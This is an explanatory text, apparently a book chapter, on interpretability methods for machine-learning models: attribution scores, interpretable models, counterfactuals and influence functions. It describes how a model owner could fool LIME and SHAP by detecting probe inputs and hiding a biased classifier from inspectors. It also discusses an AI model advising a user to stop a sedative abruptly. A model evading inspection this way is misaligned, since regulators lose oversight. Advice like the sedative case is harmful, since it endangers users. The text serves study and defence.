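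A gradient can be zero for a feature that mattered a lot. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone produced the output. Similarly, an applicant's income would get a score of zero if it were far above what the bank requires, even though it secured the loan.

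Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα

These scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. They depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel scores zero, even if the network recognises a cat by its black fur.

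Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even when both work as intended. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is zero for both, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

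### Two lending rules with the same scores

Even an exact Shapley value may not tell developers what they want to know. Suppose one model grants a loan only if income is high and debt is low, while another grants it if income is high or debt is low. Write 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal:

| Applicant | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0 | 0 |
| High income, high debt | 0 | 1 |
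| Low income, low debt | 0 | 1 |
| High income, low debt | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an applicant has high income and low debt, and the baseline has neither. In the AND model, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. In the OR model, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models.

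If her income falls, she loses the loan under the AND model but keeps it under the OR model, even though her scores were the same in both. A refused applicant with low income and high debt has a similar problem. Against a baseline of high income and low debt, each of her features scores −0.5 in both models. A higher income alone would get her the loan under the OR model but not under the AND model, and she can't tell from her scores which model is being used.

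To calculate the scores, the software had to find out what the model decides for an applicant with high income and high debt. That decision is enough to tell the two models apart, but it was lost when the software averaged the results.

LIME's scores may differ between the two models, depending on its settings. If the linear fit gives all four applicants in the table equal weight, each feature again scores 0.5 in both models. If it uses only the successful applicant and the two who differ from her in one feature, each feature scores 1 in the AND model and 0 in the OR model, which correctly gives the effect of changing one feature.

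### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores can be just as uninformative for a very wide class of models. The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds together separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorems assume continuous features, so the two lending rules illustrate the result but aren't strictly covered by it.

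Suppose a developer wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's risk score, and all she has is the attribution scores. She can use any rule she likes to turn them into an answer. Call the rule's sensitivity its lowest chance of answering "lower" across all the models for which that is correct, and its specificity its lowest chance of answering "raise" across all the models for which that is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

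specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result than a coin toss, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5.

A model with one feature, the applicant's income, shows why. If the output is 0.7 at the applicant's income and averages 0.4 over the baseline, completeness fixes the score for income at 0.3. The score is the same whether the output is rising or falling with income at that point. The proof extends this to many features. It requires a baseline that includes inputs some distance from the applicant's, and a class of models flexible enough for the output's slope to change between the two, as ordinary neural networks are.

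A guarantee has to cover every model in the class, including ones that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied features by up to 10% of their range to find the real effects, then checked whether the attribution scores could have revealed them. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to the level of guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

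The theorems show that developers can't infer the effect of a change directly from a SHAP or integrated-gradients score without further assumptions about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival because their Shapley values were near zero, but a value near zero doesn't in general imply that there is no effect.

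Despite these theorems, the scores are informative for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Developers can also change the input and run the model again, though this can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features and an output whose maximum rate of change is known. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. For a small credit model, that many runs would take little compute.

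### Maps that ignore the model

Some attribution scores barely depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

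Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels had positive and negative scores, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so someone who judged the map by eye could have thought it still explained the network.

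A method that fails these tests on a network can't help anyone debug that network, though it may still work elsewhere. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a reply from 2021, used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the modified tests, and its maps highlighted that object.

Passing the weight test doesn't show that a map is correct, either, because a method could respond to every weight and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier and found that its maps changed a great deal. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test can't establish that.

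### When methods disagree

Developers who run several methods on the same output will often get different explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One was COMPAS, a set of records on American defendants that researchers often use to study predictions of reoffending. For a neural network trained on its seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

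On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When scoring single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, were almost uncorrelated (0.001). Disagreement generally seemed to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements at work. In a separate survey, 14 practitioners who had encountered them described how they decided which method to believe. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

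These results make it hard to treat any one method's ranking as the true order of how much each input matters to the model. The disagreement also creates an opportunity for abuse, since a bank that wanted to avoid discussing home addresses could run six methods and publish the one that ranks address lowest. But disagreement does not prove that every method is wrong. When a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients and Shapley values differ because they measure different things. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods differ even in what they assume an explanation to be, so comparing them may sometimes be meaningless.

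Agreement between methods doesn't by itself show that their scores are right either, because developers may be able to increase it through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, a 2023 paper, proposes training models so that developers can adjust how much the methods agree.

### Giving a biased model innocent scores

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2019) describes how a company could hide a model's bias from a regulator that it knows will inspect the model with these methods. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike real data. The company can therefore add a detector that distinguishes real inputs from altered ones, then use a biased classifier for decisions about real people and a harmless one for the inputs that LIME and SHAP create.

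Slack and colleagues built such models for COMPAS, for data on crime in American communities, and for German loan applications. For COMPAS and crime, the biased classifier used only race and the harmless one used a feature unrelated to race. For the loans, the biased classifier used only gender and the harmless one used the size of the repayments relative to income. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case in the COMPAS and crime data and for 91% of the loan applications. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP, where it moved the top score away from race or gender in 84% of COMPAS cases, 100% of crime cases and 85% of loan cases. When the harmless classifier used two features instead of one, the SHAP figures for COMPAS and crime fell to 67% and 71%.

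The models built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the biased classifier on test data, but those built to fool SHAP did so in only 75% to 91% of cases, because their detectors sometimes mistook real people for altered inputs. Models built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, so an inspector who uses both has a better chance of detecting the bias. Researchers are still working on defences. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, is about foiling these attacks, according to its subtitle.

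Attribution scores that show no bias are therefore poor evidence that a model is fair if its owner had a motive to cheat. A developer examining her own model has less reason to worry, although the model might still behave strangely on unrealistic inputs by accident. The trick hides the bias only in the explanations. The model still discriminates against real people, so a regulator can find the bias by comparing its decisions across racial groups.

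### Scores as leads to check

Attribution methods are easiest to defend when developers treat a score as a lead and then test it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it labelled 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME's scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. The training data confirmed that this pattern was an accident of how the messages were collected, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of them and 99% of those were about atheism.

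The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a new set of websites about the two subjects. The researchers then removed many of the words that would not generalise and retrained it. Its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the websites, so a developer who trusted the original test would have picked the worse classifier.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. LIME's explanations highlighted the snow, and most of the students who saw them spotted the problem. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow could also paste a husky onto a snowy background and see whether the label changes.

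The bank's developers can similarly test a high score for place of birth by changing that entry on real applications and counting how many decisions flip. If many do, the model relies on place of birth, even if the scoring method has theoretical faults. With only a few features, they could skip the scores and test every one. The scores save more work when the input has thousands of words or pixels.

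If no decisions flip, the model may still use the features the developers changed. Under the OR model, changing either of the successful applicant's features alone doesn't change the decision, although the model uses both. The developers would also have to change features in combination.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for scientific research. Scientists learn from simplified models that they know are partly false, and Oh argues that they can also learn from approximate explanations if they state the limits and test the claims. Oh explicitly excludes methods that do no better than random scores, so the argument does not contradict Bilodeau and colleagues.

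### The sedative answer

Attribution methods explain a number, but the assistant that told a user to stop her sedative tonight produced text. Its developers could choose a number, such as the probability that "tonight" follows "You should stop", and score each word of the user's message for its effect on that number. This would explain only the choice of one word. If the assistant had written "straight away" instead, the advice would have been just as dangerous, but the number and perhaps the scores would have been different.

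A message of 200 words has more than 10⁶⁰ subsets, so developers can only estimate its Shapley values from a tiny sample. Integrated gradients require far less calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues needed only 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input. Deleting words also produces odd messages. Without "not", a sentence may mean the opposite, and without "sedative", the user seems to be asking about giving up something else. Developers may learn little about the assistant's reply to the original message from its replies to these altered ones.

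Krishna and colleagues found the severe disagreement on a news classifier that was tiny compared with a commercial assistant, and its texts were short. If disagreement grows with the number of features and the complexity of the model, it should be worse for the assistant, although that is an extrapolation.

A more basic difficulty is that attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the words in the input, so they can't identify a missing consideration. The assistant failed to take into account that sudden withdrawal can cause seizures, which the user's message didn't mention. The developers would probably learn more by changing "a year" to "a week", or the sedative to a vitamin, and reading the new answers.

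### What developers can do with the scores

The scores help developers predict what a model will do only close to the input, and only if the model behaves fairly simply there. Budding and Zednik expected top-down methods such as LIME to help with prediction. The results on tabular data partly support this, but those for SHAP and integrated gradients do not. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares local approximations to Newtonian physics, which engineers can use safely because they know where it stops being accurate. Developers seldom know this about an attribution score. To find out what the model will do with a different input, they can usually run it on that input.

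The scores give some help with control, because they can show developers where to intervene. For example, deleting the message headers and retraining produced a better classifier. But developers can't tell from the scores what an intervention will do, as the AND and OR models show, or what side effects it will have, such as heavier reliance on home address after the bank deletes place of birth.

These scores are least useful for justifying what a model does. A low score for place of birth does not show that a bank was right to refuse an applicant, because another method might have given a high score and a dishonest bank could have arranged the low one. If the developers confirm a high score, the bank may be unable to defend the refusal. Even an accurate score does not answer an applicant who objects to being judged by her address, and Mittelstadt and colleagues say that local explanations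 are no evidence that a model is acceptable overall.

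## Simpler models: extracted rules and models built to be readable

Attribution scores describe one output at a time. A developer who wants to understand the whole credit model could instead train a small decision tree or a short list of rules to copy it. Or she could replace it with a model simple enough to read.

### Copying an opaque model

To make a copy, which researchers call a global surrogate, the developer runs the credit model on many applications and records its decisions. She then trains a small tree to reproduce those decisions, ignoring whether the applicants really repaid their loans. The tree might refuse everyone who earns less than £20,000, and everyone else who has moved house in the past year and owes more than £5,000. (LIME also fits a simple copy, but only around a single input.)

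The usual measure of a copy is its fidelity, the share of new cases in which it gives the same output as the model:

fidelity = cases where copy and model agree ÷ all cases

Developers who want a copy to warn them of the model's failures need to measure its fidelity on the model's errors separately. Suppose the copy agrees with the model on 9,500 of 10,000 cases, a fidelity of 95%, and the model makes 500 errors. Those errors could be exactly the 500 cases on which the two disagree. Since the only possible outputs are "grant" and "refuse", the copy would then be right about all 10,000 cases and would predict none of the model's failures. If the errors all fell among the agreements instead, the copy would reproduce every one of them, and its fidelity would still be 95%.

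A copy can also match a model's outputs while using different features, as in Budding and Zednik's example of the pointy ears. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a copy can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS calculates from other features. COMPAS might still treat Black defendants worse, even if it does not use race.

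Rudin prefers to call such copies "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. On that view, a rule in a copy, like an attribution score, gives the developer a hypothesis that they still have to test on the model itself.

### Rules, points and curves

Rudin's alternative is to use a readable model from the start. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules, produced this one from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

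- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for these data in under a minute.

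Another algorithm, RiskSLIM, produces scoring systems that people can add up in their heads. One of them predicts the risk of arrest within three years of release. Its rules include adding one point for at least two prior arrests, adding one for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and subtracting one for being 40 or older. The predicted risk is 26.9% for a score of 0, 50.0% for a score of 1, and 73.1% for a score of 2.

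A generalised additive model replaces points with curves. Mumuni and Mumuni give its formula as

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve, learned from data, that depends on only one feature. Suppose the bank used such a model and the refused applicant's score was 0.300 + 0.150 for her income + 0.350 for her home district − 0.006 for her age, which makes 0.794. Anyone with graphs of the curves could check this.

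Developers can also edit the curves. Suppose risk falls as income rises, except for a bump near £40,000 where a few borrowers happened to default. Flattening the bump lowers the scores of applicants in that range by an amount the developer can read off the graph, and leaves everyone else's score unchanged. Removing the curve for home district lowers the refused applicant's score to 0.444. The developer still needs data to find out how either edit affects the bank's losses.

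This simplicity means that one feature cannot change the effect of another. If a rich applicant and a poor applicant owe the same amount, an extra £10,000 of debt adds equally to both their scores. Mumuni and Mumuni add that the models are easy to read only when their curves are few and smooth.

### Concept bottleneck models

Rules and curves are readable only if the inputs mean something to people, and nobody could make sense of a curve for a single pixel. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore split an image model into two parts. One part, g, predicts a set of concepts that people have named, and the other, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

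answer = f(g(image))

One model estimates ten clinical concepts from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to predict the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that value and the model will recalculate the severity.

*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured the gain from such corrections in diagnosing ARDS, a severe lung condition. A model that combined standard concepts with extra ones from a language model was 79% accurate. Correcting the standard concepts raised its accuracy to 85%, correcting the extra ones to 94%, and correcting both to 96%. These gains depend on someone knowing the concepts' true values, and a doctor who knew all of them might have little need for the model.

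The concepts may also carry hidden information. These models often store a concept as a number rather than a plain yes or no. Values of 0.91 and 0.94 may both mean "bone spur", but f can learn to use the difference as a signal of something else in the x-ray. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that it tends to occur when the named concepts leave out something that the task requires. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as

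leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the leakage is 6 percentage points. A radiologist reading the concepts cannot see the information behind those 6 points and may erase some of it when she corrects a value.

Correct information can make a model's answers worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with 50 named concepts and a separate channel for other information, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. In classifiers trained to do well once every concept was correct, 91.2% of the orders still passed through a point where the average loss, a measure of error, was higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for harmful corrections during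 training reduced this to 51.4%. The increases in loss were small, and accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless if a model preserves the extra information and keeps it separate from the values that people correct. Verghese and colleagues proved that these conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. The part of the model that produces the answer may have learned to rely on particular combinations of mistaken concepts and extra information, and a correction breaks up those combinations.

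### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

Rudin argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Part of her argument is that people make mistakes when they use a model they cannot inspect. COMPAS scores do not depend on how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this may fail to allow for it. Each score also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, and nobody can easily see which mistakes matter. The company that sells the scores profits from keeping the model secret and does not suffer when a score is wrong.

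She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version of the proposal would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable models are.

These proposals would change little if readable models were usually much less accurate. Mumuni and Mumuni say that more readable models tend to be less accurate, though they add that simple models do well on simple problems. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and points out that a well-known chart of the trade-off, from the American defence research agency DARPA, is not based on any data.

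Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables whose columns mean something to people. The three rules from CORELS are about as accurate as COMPAS. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, but she reports that standard machine learning methods do no better at predicting reoffending. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team find faults in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

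Results from two fields cannot answer the question for every tabular dataset, but a bank can train both kinds of model on its own records and compare them. Rudin admits that good readable models take more expert time and computation to build.

With images, the effect on accuracy varies by task. On knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues' best concept models had slightly lower error than an ordinary model (0.418 against 0.441). On photographs of 200 bird species, their best concept model misidentified 19.9% and the ordinary model 17.5%. Training the concept model's two parts independently raised its error on birds to 24.0%.

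Text is even harder for readable models to handle. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of language models, concludes that readable designs typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that Rudin's advice assumes a choice that developers in many fields no longer have, since "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli suggests using a language model to extract facts from text and a readable probabilistic model, specified by experts, to draw conclusions from them. This would not suit an assistant that has to answer questions on any subject, but a bank that receives applications as letters could use it. Even then, the language model might extract the wrong facts.

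### Readable language models

Some researchers have tried to make the language model itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The parts needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

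One of these models determined whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list incorrectly. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made that error. Developers want predictions like this one, which identified a failure on inputs that nobody had tried.

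But the sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it is still difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) reduced the extra computation with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that lets only a small set of internal features through at each layer. They estimate that it takes 8 to 14 times as much computation to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. Its features are unlabeled, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to.

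Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, starts with the names. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits its internal state, just before the output, into about 33,000 named concepts, a larger number of unnamed ones and a remainder. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum:

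score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Before the model learned to follow instructions, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the total size of these contributions on average. The developers considered dropping the remainder but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Among ordinary models of similar size, LLaMA2 7B averaged 48.2%, LLaMA3 8B 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B 67.3%. Those models were trained with more computation, so readability does not explain the whole gap. In smaller experiments on matched pairs of models, Madsen and colleagues found that adding concepts reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. After instruction training, however, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for LLaMA3 8B. Today's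 commercial assistants are far more capable than any of these models.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is an artefact of how models are designed. They trained small language models on children's stories and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that used only named concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an opaque one. Adding a remainder, a part of the model that nobody can read, closed most of the gap. When they switched off the remainder in their best readable model, its perplexity rose to roughly that of the concepts-only model, so much of its accuracy still depended on the unreadable part.

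Even the readable part of a model can be too large for a person to follow. When Barbiero and colleagues excluded Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts, its choice of the next word still depended on about 500 named ones. Limiting the model to 16 named concepts made its predictions worse.

If the assistant in the sedative case had Steerling-8B's design, its developers could see which concepts favoured the word "tonight". They could also see whether a concept for withdrawal symptoms was active, if the library contained one, which would help them find the missing consideration that attribution scores could not reveal. If that concept was inactive, they would not see why the earlier layers had left it so. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) argues that concept layers in general show only one cross-section of a computation with many steps, and that making every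 part of a language model readable would greatly reduce the number of concepts it could represent.

The developers could try strengthening the missing concept. When Madsen and colleagues did this with an early version of Steerling-8B, the chosen concepts were more strongly present in the text than when they put them in a prompt. But the text was less fluent, and prompting did better overall. Further training made the concepts stronger and the text more fluent.

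### What simpler models give developers

A copy helps developers predict a model's outputs where they have checked that it matches the model, but it may miss the failures they are worried about. It gives them little control, because changing the copy does not change the original, which may use different features. It is also a poor basis for justifying decisions, since an applicant who showed that one of the copy's rules was wrong might not have shown anything wrong with the bank's model.

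With a short rule list or a few curves, developers can work out any output by hand and know how an edit will change every score, but they still need data to learn which outputs will be wrong. Budding and Zednik's division between methods that start from behaviour and methods that start from parts hardly applies here, because the rules are the model's parts and also describe its behaviour. Concept bottleneck models extend some of this control to images, but developers have to test whether corrections help. Readable language models offer less control, and so far the most readable ones are small or expensive.

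Readable models are most useful for justification, because people can dispute the actual grounds of a decision. Under the CORELS rules, a 19-year-old man with no criminal record is predicted to be arrested because of his age and sex. He can see that this is the whole reason and object that he has done nothing wrong. A court would still have to justify treating him as a risk on those grounds, and the rules' accuracy would not be enough. For the bank's credit model, a readable replacement may be as accurate or nearly so, and the developers should at least build one and compare before settling for explanations of an opaque model.

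## Comparison cases: altered inputs and influential training examples

An applicant who is refused a loan may care more about what would have changed the decision than about how the credit model works. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to her application that would have got her the loan. Developers can make a similar comparison using training-data attribution, which estimates how the model would behave if certain examples had been left out of its training data.

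### The nearest approved application

Training normally holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and look for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output she needs. The first term is a loss that grows as the output gets further from y′, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered data and the real data. The software raises λ, the weight on the loss, until the output is close enough to y′.

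For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which means that half of all applicants are within that distance of the median. Dividing by it stops a pound of income from counting as much as a year of age. Adding up plain differences instead of squared ones also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

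Suppose the bank lends to anyone with a risk score of 0.5 or less. The applicant who scored 0.794 is 27 and earns £22,000, and the median absolute deviations are £6,000 for income and 10 years for age. The search might find that the model would approve her if she earned £31,000, a distance of 9,000 ÷ 6,000 = 1.5, or if she were 12 years older, a distance of 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. The nearest counterfactual then changes her age, which she can't control, so the developers might hold age fixed and search again.

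### Why one refusal has many counterfactuals

Any set of changes that lowers the applicant's score to 0.5 is a counterfactual, so she probably has many. Under the OR lending rule, an applicant with low income and high debt has two simple counterfactuals, while under the AND rule she has to change both features. The counterfactuals therefore differ between two models that had identical Shapley values.

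The search can also give different answers from different random starting points, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several of them. A bank can still pick the ones that suit it, as it can with attribution scores, but with this method everything it tells the applicant will be true.

Which counterfactual is nearest depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With squared distances and no scaling, the search proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student. It also treated race, coded as 0 or 1, as an ordinary number and proposed values such as −0.3. The researchers fixed the problem with race by running the search separately for each value and keeping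 the nearer result. The bank's developers could do the same with home districts.

With a better distance measure, the nearest counterfactual for one Black student raised the student's exam score and changed their race to white. This proves that the model's prediction for this student depended on race. The same model's counterfactuals for two white students changed only their exam scores. An examiner who saw only those two might have concluded that the model ignored race.

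With images, the nearest counterfactual is often useless. Researchers who attack image classifiers use almost the same optimisation to find changes too small for people to see that make the classifier give a completely different answer. The altered image is very close to the original but doesn't resemble anything a camera would produce. The assistant's developers could have the same problem. If adding a comma to the user's message turns the sedative answer into a safe one, they have found a counterfactual but learned almost nothing about why the assistant gave the bad advice.

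### Changing the application and changing the applicant

A counterfactual describes what happens when someone edits the model's input, which may differ from what happens when the applicant changes her life. The formula lets each feature vary while the others stay the same, but the job that pays £31,000 may be in another city, so her address changes along with her income and the model refuses her again. Or she may move to a district that the model favours and get the loan, although she is no more likely to repay it.

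Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the features as independent. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build, and that people can use counterfactuals without such models to check their data for mistakes. This seems right for the applicant whose bank counted only one of her two jobs. If the bank tells her that an income of £31,000 would have been enough, and she already earns that, she knows what to dispute. The argument is weaker when the bank presents the counterfactual as advice.

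The advice can also go out of date. Suppose the applicant spends a year raising her income to £31,000, but by then the bank has retrained the model on newer records that include more defaults, and the new model would approve someone like her only at £34,000. She is refused even though the explanation was true of the old model and she followed it. Following the advice can itself make it out of date. If many risky borrowers move to a favoured district, defaults there will rise and the next model will favour it less. Even retraining on the same records could shift the limit, since the same data can lead to different models, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC*. The bank could promise to honour its advice for a year, but she would then be relying on the promise rather than the explanation.

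A counterfactual predicts the model's output exactly, but only for one input. The developers can run the model with an income of £31,000 and confirm that it approves her. They can't infer that it would approve her neighbour at the same income. They also can't infer that it would approve her at £40,000, because risk may not fall steadily with income. Counterfactuals give the developers little control, because searching for one doesn't change the model. To find out why the limit is £31,000, they have to look at the training data.

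### Removing one number from four

A small model shows how training-data attribution works. The model outputs a single number θ, set in training to minimise the average of ½(θ − z)² over the training examples z. If the examples are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best θ is their mean, 4. Without the 10, the best θ would be 2, so the true effect of removing it is a shift of −2.

An influence estimate tries to predict this shift without retraining. Give the 10 a weight w, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the 10 is missing. The output is then

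θ(w) = (1 + 2 + 3 + 10w) ÷ (3 + w)

At w = 1, the output rises by 1.5 per unit of weight. If that rate held down to w = 0, removing the 10 would change the output by −1.5, which is the influence estimate. The estimate understates the drop because the rate grows as the weight falls, reaching about 2.7 at w = 0.

The estimates for removing the 1, the 2 and the 3 are +0.75, +0.5 and +0.25, while the true shifts are about +1, +0.67 and +0.33. Every estimate is three quarters of the true shift, so the method still ranks the examples correctly. With 1,000 numbers, each estimate would be 99.9% of the true shift. Removing several examples at once increases the error. The estimates for the 3 and the 10 add up to −1.25, but removing both shifts the output by −2.5.

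### The influence function

For a model with many weights, the influence score of training example z on a query q is

score = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on the training example, which measures how fast its error on z would rise if each weight increased slightly. In the small model, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6.
- H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss over all the training data. High curvature means that the data hold the weights firmly in place. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the pull of one example into the distance that the weights would move without it. In the small model, H is 1.
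- ∇L(q) is the gradient of the loss on the query, such as the sedative question together with the assistant's bad answer. It converts the movement of the weights into a change in that loss. To predict a change in the output itself, developers use the gradient of the output instead, which is 1 in the small model.

Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted change if z were missing, which here is 1 × 1 × (−6) ÷ 4 = −1.5. When q is the sedative answer, a positive score means the loss would rise without z, so z made the answer more likely.

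Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate this assumption, and the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. The Hessian is also very large, with a billion rows and columns for a model with a billion weights, so developers use approximations. TRAK, for example, compresses the gradients by random projection, and EK-FAC approximates the curvature of the network's layers.

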